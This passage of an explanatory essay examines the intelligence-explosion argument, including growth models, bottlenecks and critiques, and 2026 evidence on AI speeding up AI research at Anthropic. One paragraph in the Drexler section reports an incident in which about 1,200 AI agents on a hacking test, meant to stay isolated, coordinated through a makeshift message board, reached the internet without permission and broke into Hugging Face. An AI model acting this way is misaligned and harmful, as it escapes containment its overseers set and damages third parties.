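The extension premise depends on how people first produce AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, having better sex wouldn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't help much either, because a perfect copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning is more promising, since developers can improve the training or do more of it. The progress from GPT-2 to models that argue as well as champions came largely from such changes to training. This is the kind of method Chalmers had in mind, though the progress so far doesn't prove that it will keep working beyond the human level.

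The amplification premise is Good's argument with its missing assumption stated. Chalmers calls that assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, no later generation is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

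Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Turing. The difference in ability between Turing and an average person was small compared with the range of possible minds, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage can make a great difference to one discovery, but a long chain of improvements also requires each discovery to make the next one equally likely, which the example doesn't show. Chalmers admitted that the issue was difficult, and was disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper concentrated on it.

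All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to continue. Diminishing returns don't count, because they would mean the systems lacked that ability. Chalmers thought a decision to stop was the most likely defeater. However, when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such research, they agreed it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

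### What the first machine has to be good at

Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. Chalmers makes this explicit in a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability *G*, where systems with more of *G* can create systems with proportionately more of it. His example is programming. It also requires that some other ability *H* that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, grows as *G* grows.

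The first machine could therefore be narrow. A system that could only write and test software for training neural networks couldn't discuss preschool subsidies or plan a holiday, but it could start the loop if it could build a better version of itself and that version could do the same. Chalmers allows that the process might begin with a system far below the human level overall, though he notes that people are the clearest example of something with the required ability.

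Project Debater had no such ability. It could have found newspaper sentences in favour of funding AI research, but it couldn't have proposed or tested a new training method. AlphaZero looks closer because it improved by playing against itself. But only its play improved. Its training algorithm stayed as its programmers had written it, and people had to design the next system.

The connection between *G* and *H* matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI might become extremely good at reducing the cost of training AI while getting only slightly better at treating cancer. That would be an explosion of a kind, but most people might barely notice it at first.

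Language models learn to debate and to program through much the same training, so the two skills tend to improve together. Skill in debate is therefore an indirect sign that a model may be able to help with AI research. It isn't a very useful sign, because people can test a model's programming directly.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard model of research that makes Good's missing assumption more precise. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues adapt from the economist Charles Jones, the quality of AI, *A*, grows at a rate that depends on research effort, *R*:

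growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

One measure of *A* is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. The number λ measures how much progress increases with more research. It is usually below 1 because additional researchers duplicate some of the others' work. The number β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as AI improves.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, improving AI also increases *R*. In the simplest case, AI that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same computers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and

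growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.55, so that λ − β = 0.2, and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. The doubled research effort then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68. Together they make progress about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would fit into

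12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, then λ − β = −0.25. Ideas become harder to find faster than research effort can compensate, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

| Total improvement in *A* | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
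| About a million times (20 doublings) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |

These values are illustrative, but they show that a small difference between λ and β can change the outcome. Progress accelerates when λ is larger, continues at a steady exponential rate when the two are equal, and slows down when β is larger, though AI still improves without any fixed ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition for acceleration as a single number, the "returns to research effort", which here is λ ÷ β and must exceed 1.

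The accelerating case also looks unremarkable for a long time. After five doublings, it is only about a year ahead of steady growth. No doubling takes less than a month until the nineteenth, which begins after about seven years. An observer who waited until the pace was obviously extraordinary would have very little time to react.

No real machine could become infinitely good after 93 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for the infinite case and call the milder one "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues call it an explosion if AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The milder definition is more useful because a thousandfold improvement in a year would matter a great deal even if progress then stopped.

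### Bottlenecks

The simple model assumes that research effort keeps up with AI quality. But AI researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas, and better software doesn't by itself supply more of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore makes research effort depend on both the computing power available for research, *K*, and the amount of thinking, *L*. How much this matters depends on whether one can replace the other. If each is badly needed, the formula might be

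*R* = 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

With *K* and *L* both at 1, *R* is 1. Multiplying the thinking by 100 without changing the computers raises *R* only to 1.98, and even unlimited thinking can't raise it above 2, so any explosion would soon end.

If thinking can partly replace experiments, the formula might instead be *R* = √(*K* × *L*), and 100 times as much thinking would raise *R* tenfold. But *R* would then grow only with the square root of *A*, and the condition for acceleration would become λ/2 > β. Even a moderate shortage of computers can therefore reverse the result. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.55, each doubling would take 13% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time as in the simple model.

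Cunningham and colleagues mention a way round this, in which better AI earns money that buys more computers. But new chip factories and power stations take years to build, so this loop is much slower than one that runs on software alone.

Tasks that AI can't do are another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that an explosion could still happen if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but they note that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

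Some research also takes time however clever the researcher is. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 93-month example, every doubling after the eleventh would have to take less than three months. Developers could perhaps avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or finding faster ways to train, but it isn't clear how much either would help.

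### Speed and intelligence

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes six objections to an intelligence explosion. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers each objection, though he had made similar ones two years earlier.

One of Walsh's objections is that faster computers don't necessarily produce greater intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. This is speculation, as he more or less admits. A better answer is that Good's machine, unlike the dog, can already do the task. Speed wouldn't help someone who can't design AI at all, but a competent engineer working 1,000 times faster would do about three years of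 work in a day.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) examines the difference between speed and intelligence more closely. He considers a simulated world full of intelligent programs, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the programs and their surroundings speed up equally, the only change the programs notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside would see the programs become too fast to follow, and might eventually be unable to distinguish their activity from noise. There would be a speed explosion, but perhaps nobody could observe an intelligence explosion.

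The more practical case is a program that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, but Hutter notes that there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a biologist still has to wait for the cells to grow. Chalmers replies that speed can amount to something close to superintelligence. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us.

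Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the point about waiting into a calculation. A researcher chooses which idea to test next. With probability *s*, skill leads directly to a productive idea. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and succeeds with probability *u*, the share of available ideas that are productive. So

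chance of picking a productive idea = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

If 5% of ideas are productive, a researcher with skill *s* = 0.9 picks a productive one 90.5% of the time, and a researcher with *s* = 0.1 does so 14.5% of the time. The more skilled researcher is therefore about six times as fast, and would never be more than nine times as fast, however rare productive ideas became. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked a productive idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were quick, as on a computer.

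The ceiling results partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. His researcher can only choose among existing ideas, and every test takes a fixed time. A cleverer researcher might invent a new idea, or a test that took a tenth as long. Still, Luuk is right that superhuman intelligence wouldn't produce medicines or new materials overnight. His argument is weaker against an explosion in AI itself, because researchers can test many ideas about AI on a computer, and he acknowledges that purely digital work faces fewer delays.

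### Is the human level special?

Walsh also objects that believers in a singularity treat human intelligence as a tipping point. They rarely say whether they mean the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. He argues that the history of science gives us little reason to think humans are special. He adds that the argument assumes people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the process, which is part of what it is supposed to prove.

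Yampolskiy replies with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a universal computer can. This ability would make human intelligence special, but laptops have it too, except that their memory is limited, and they have not designed better laptops in the decades they have existed.

The growth model gives a simpler reason why something might change near the human level. People now do most of the difficult parts of AI research, so *R* depends mainly on the number of researchers. Once machines can do the same work as well and as cheaply, *R* depends mainly on the machines. The important threshold is matching people at AI research, which a system might do long before or long after it matches them at everything else. Walsh accepts that there may be a tipping point somewhere.

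Another objection, which he considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve how they learned. Similarly, people find it much easier to learn Portuguese than to become better at learning languages in general.

Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence surpasses people in every field, including AI research, so it could improve its successor if anyone could. That follows from the definition but doesn't show that such improvements exist, and Yampolskiy calls the objection probably the strongest of the six. It is decisive against the idea that a debating machine or a chess program might set off an explosion. It is now much weaker against language models, which by 2026 were writing most of the code at the companies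 that build them, according to Chan and colleagues. Writing code is only part of research, but a system would need that skill to improve its own training.

### Diminishing returns

AI projects often make rapid progress at first and then get stuck. Walsh argues that self-improvement could follow the same pattern. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system could improve itself forever without becoming even twice as intelligent as it was after the first improvement. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that understanding natural intelligence required ever more specialised knowledge and called this the "complexity brake".

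Yampolskiy points out that shrinking improvements can still add up to an unlimited total, as in the series

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This is true, but the total grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. The series shows that diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling, but this kind of growth wouldn't count as an explosion unless the generations also followed one another very quickly.

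Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence to overcome the case for scepticism. His reasons include that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of the research can delay all the rest, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance.

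*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for the first of these. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 maintaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

This evidence weakens Good's argument less than it first appears to. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. In the growth model, a constant pace means that *R*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so λ ÷ β would be about 5. If chips had done their own research, and doubling the number of transistors had doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find.

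Chips may be a poor guide to AI, since few technologies have improved so much, and better chips didn't do the research. But the calculation shows that Thorstad's first reason isn't enough by itself. The sceptic has to show that machines can't increase research effort fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the available evidence suggests they can in the case of AI software.

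Thorstad's other reasons are harder to answer, because a slow part of the research would hold back progress even if ideas were plentiful. He is also right that Chalmers's example of Turing is far too little support for a thesis about dozens of generations of machines. So nobody can settle the matter by general argument, and estimates of λ, β and the bottlenecks in actual AI research remain very uncertain.

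### Limits to intelligence

The speed of light and the behaviour of atoms limit any machine. Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have limits, and sees no reason why they should be far above the human level. Yampolskiy agrees that there are limits but thinks they may be too distant to matter. He also speculates that some physical constants may change. This suggestion is unnecessary and makes his answer less convincing.

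Hutter gives more helpful examples from games. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play perfectly, and no intelligence can do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computation, so programs can keep getting closer to it. In a formal theory that Hutter helped to develop, intelligence in general resembles chess. Every system has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, and an ideal system that no real computer could run has the highest score.

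Hutter shows that whether an explosion seems possible depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A scale that stops at 1 seems to rule one out, but if we convert a score of *I* to 1/(1 − *I*), a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000. We can't tell from either scale whether the difference would matter. A tiny advantage decides the outcome of some competitions, but no further advantage is possible in noughts and crosses. Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he can't rule it out.

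Walsh's remaining objection is that some problems become harder much faster than computers improve. If a problem with *n* items takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems, called undecidable, can't be solved by any computer. Yampolskiy replies that a machine could be superintelligent without solving either kind. Delivery companies, for example, don't find the perfect route for every van, because a good one is enough. Nobody has shown that designing better AI requires solving such problems perfectly.

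Limits therefore guarantee that an explosion would end, but they don't show that it couldn't start or that it would end near the human level.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 relies more on extending past trends than on Good's loop. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature follows S-shaped curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten as they approach a ceiling. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is still growing at 99% of its original percentage rate, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

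Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new one takes over when the old one slows down, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That has happened several times in computing, though it isn't a law. Hutter, who is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, warns that Kurzweil's plots depend on which events he chose.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, uses longer trends. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that intelligent machines could bring another such change, with the economy doubling every month or even every week. Growth can therefore speed up enormously, but two earlier changes are poor evidence about when the next will happen or whether AI will cause it.

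### Drexler's services

Good and Chalmers describe a series of machines, each of which creates the next. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about molecular manufacturing, instead expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate contracts and another design circuits. Others would do parts of AI research, such as suggesting new network designs, running experiments or checking the results.

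Together these services could improve AI faster and faster, even if none was general or had any aim beyond its current task. The collection could cover an ever wider range of work because some services would develop new ones. Drexler concluded that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals over a long period. A service that designs a circuit and then stops has no further goal that switching it off would obstruct.

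The growth model depends on how much research effort there is, not on who supplies it, so a million separate services could produce the same acceleration as one agent. Drexler's proposal is therefore an objection to the assumption that general AI has to come before an intelligence explosion, not to the explosion itself.

One reply is that competition will favour agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued that an agent is more useful to its owner than a tool that only gives advice, and that it can learn better because it chooses which information to gather. A company whose AI runs the whole delivery network may beat one whose managers have to approve every route. Chalmers had also considered AI without goals of its own. He thought it could be a useful first step but was likely to be unstable in the long run, because somebody would eventually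 build AI with goals.

Giving AI systems bounded tasks also doesn't guarantee that they will stay within them. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents tests of their hacking skills and meant each agent to work in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were more general than the services Drexler had in mind, so the incident doesn't refute his design. But it shows that dividing work among many systems makes them safe only if the systems stay within those divisions.

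Project Debater resembles a small version of Drexler's collection because it has separate modules, but engineers had to design and connect every part. In Drexler's version, AI services would do much of that work, so the range of tasks could grow without needing proportionally more engineers. He could therefore accept that Project Debater was a dead end and still hope that general ability would come from combining narrow parts.

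So far, people have built general models first and then made services out of them. DeepDebater, for example, gives all its debating jobs to copies of a single language model. This arrangement keeps Drexler's division of labour, since each copy has a limited job and no goal beyond the debate. But it relies on the kind of general system he hoped to avoid, because the same model could both write debate speeches and test training software.

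## AI systems doing AI research in 2026

Good's loop requires machines that are skilled at improving AI. In 2026 the leading AI companies published figures on how much of this work their models were doing. In November an independent organisation estimated how much faster one of those companies was progressing, and how much of the speedup came from AI.

### What the systems do and what people still do

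To improve a language model, a researcher thinks of a change, such as a better way to choose training text, and decides whether it is worth the computing time to test. Someone then codes and runs a small experiment, fixes whatever breaks and interprets the results. If the change helps a small model, senior staff decide whether to risk it in a training run that may last months.

Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company was adding to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Models can also finish long programming jobs when the goal is exact. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, helped to run a test called MirrorCode, in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. METR's *研究*, the Chinese version of its research list, reports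 that agents completed jobs that would take a person weeks, including one program of 16,000 lines. A programmer copying an existing program knows what the result should do, which is rarely true in research.

People still have to judge AI-written code. METR's *Notes* describes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic checks.

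In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is for August and covers work that Claude led under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings also require judgement. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing, and Claude finds the fault after six hours of tests, a rater could reasonably say that either of them led the work, because Claude did nearly all of it but the researcher chose the problem.

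OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. Such a system can save a researcher a great deal of time, but it could not work on a project unsupervised for a week.

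Anthropic's staff told METR about a similar arrangement, in which AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarising METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

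Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the work AI has to do itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention, and no system met that standard in 2026. A looser definition requires only that AI help people build more capable AI, which it was clearly doing, though it was harder to tell how much difference this made.

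### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes much of METR's summary. The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, records crediting advances to particular employees, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

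METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Such an index is useful because models quickly outgrow individual tests. Once every new model scores 98%, the test can no longer show which is better. The original index gives each model a capability *C*, and gives each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

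Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 should score 73%, and a model at 170 should score 88%. A statistical program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

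METR found that since October 2025 the capability of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall conclusion was more cautious. By October 2026, it judged, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

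The estimate relies heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Without such models, thezvi points out, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model in the spring and otherwise kept to its old pace.

The index also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, and METR acknowledged that the index might therefore exaggerate the improvement. As in Hutter's examples, the choice of scale also matters. Ten points near the top of the index may matter more or less to a user than ten points lower down, so doubling the points gained per year doesn't necessarily double the yearly gain in usefulness.

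### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in its training computing power. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

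One possible cause is the shift to reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out their working before they answer. The research group Epoch AI compared several explanations for recent progress and found that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models best fitted three measures of capability. On those measures, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

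This could account for a good part of METR's result. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline of 19 months contains roughly 11 months without such models and 8 with them. If reasoning models improved 2.5 times as fast as the older kind, the average rate over the baseline was

(11 × 1 + 8 × 2.5) ÷ 19 ≈ 1.63

and a steady rate of 2.5 afterwards would look like an acceleration of 2.5 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.5, even if AI had done no research. The calculation leaves out the initial jump, which would raise the baseline and make the apparent acceleration smaller. METR itself listed an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as a reason why it might have overestimated the change. But it had also seen internal records of how much more efficient the training methods had become, so it had better grounds for its 80% than anyone could have from the public scores.

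In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some of their usual tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed AI had saved them time. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR later had to redesign the experiment, partly because AI use had become so widespread that the people and tasks in the study were no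 longer representative.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to avoid relying on self-reports. He started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at the company. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

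A standard formula from economics shows how a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. If coding makes up a share *s* of the value of a researcher's work and everything else stays the same, then

increase in total output = 8^*s*

With *s* at one third, total output doubles. But Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much in 2026 as before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and total output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

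The published figures look less contradictory once it's clear what each one measures.

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Time that experienced programmers took on their own tasks | Slower, by 19% |
| METR's survey of 349 technical workers, May 2026 | Self-reported change in the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Output of a researcher at Anthropic | More than 2 times |
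| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | Self-reported productivity | About 12 times |
| METR's investigation, November 2026 | Growth of capability scores, from all causes | 1.9 times |

An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* falls near the lower end of this range. It puts the research engineering speed-up at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later.

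The gap between 12 and 1.9 still needs explaining. If AI had multiplied research effort by 12 but made progress only about 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of effort would have added just 16% to the pace. Something else, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, would have to be holding the company back severely. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, so employees more likely overestimated the effect or were thinking of the tasks where AI helped most. They may also have been counting work they wouldn't previously have bothered to do. A researcher who now makes twelve charts in the time it once took to make one probably learns most of what matters from the first three.

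### Whether Anthropic had passed a twofold speed-up

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

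METR and Anthropic were partly describing different things. METR's 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, while the statement in August concerned only the effect of AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then its own contribution is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times, which is less than two. On this reading, Anthropic's statement in August and METR's finding in November can both be right.

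They are harder to reconcile if "the work" means research alone. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, and METR found no acceleration in that growth. Suppose growth in computing power used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and research the other half. If total progress rose from 1 to 1.9 while computing's contribution stayed at 0.5, research's contribution rose from 0.5 to 1.4, a speedup of 2.8 times. The part due to AI would be a speedup of about 2.4 times. The even split is only an assumption, but any substantial contribution from computing power would mean research had sped up by more than the headline figure.

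Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case on automated research. METR found Anthropic's staff survey too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By November, METR believed that something like this had happened.

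### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed a lot. The public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only what kinds of data it had seen, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did.

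McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what had made research faster would show other companies how to speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, and the second fits Anthropic's stated concern about the pace of AI. But he accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

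Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. It isn't obvious which result would have suited it best, because investors may like a company whose products improve twice as fast as before, but regulators may not. During the investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. McCandlish said that METR was completely free to draw its own conclusions. The finding is still far better evidence than a company's claims about itself, because METR saw the data and had shown in May that it was willing to criticise Anthropic, but nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis. thezvi suggested that the US Congress should demand the full report.

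### Messier work

METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is much less capable at real research work than such tasks suggest. He compares data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI with forecasts based on time horizons.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has found that horizons grow exponentially, and forecasters have extended METR's curve to predict when AI will handle projects that take people months or years. Naam says OpenAI's internal data show a much slower rise between June and October 2026, at least for the horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

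The success rate makes a large difference. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If *h* is the length of task that it completes half the time, then its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Real models' failures don't follow such a regular pattern, but the example shows how a company can have a model with an impressive time horizon and still need people to check most of its work.

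Naam's evidence seriously challenges forecasts that predict automated research directly from test scores. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that a computer can mark, while a researcher's work includes deciding which of thirty ideas to try and noticing when a surprisingly good result comes from a faulty experiment. His evidence challenges METR's November finding less, because METR and Naam studied different companies and asked different questions. Anthropic could have doubled its rate of progress while OpenAI's models fell short of an even higher forecast. Naam notes that he used little data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published enough.

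METR's researchers share some of his doubts. In their 20 November assessment, they concluded that the abilities useful in AI research were rising quickly but becoming harder to measure. They also examined the models' strengths and the limits of their judgement.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company that progresses twice as fast isn't necessarily heading for an intelligence explosion. At a constant twice its old rate, it would make four years' worth of progress in two years. It would make 15 years' worth in the same time if its pace rose to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate in successive half-years. METR's estimate is for a single level of acceleration, and a permanent doubling could result from AI taking over the coding once and then helping no further.

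In the growth model, progress keeps accelerating if the returns to research effort are greater than 1. This number is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles when researchers double their total effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) examined ways of estimating it and found a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. If a chess program with that value did its own research, its progress would gradually slow. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2.

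The middle value implies acceleration, consistent with Eth and Davidson's conclusion, but the range includes both a rapid explosion and a clear slowdown. The range is wide partly because nobody has good records of how much effort went into past improvements in AI software. The supply of computers also grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. Davidson and Houlden thought that if AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

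METR looked for signs of a slowdown at Anthropic and found no evidence that shortages of ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It therefore thought there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. A year is also too short to distinguish the accelerating loop in the earlier example from steady growth.

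The slower loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more computers, may also be speeding up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026.

Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies' revenues. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten. If both began with the same revenue and grew at constant rates of 3.5 and 10 times a year, their total would grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company would make up a larger share of it. The total will keep growing nearly tenfold a year only if Anthropic can sustain its rate as it becomes very large, which Todd regards as the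 crucial question.

### Forecasts

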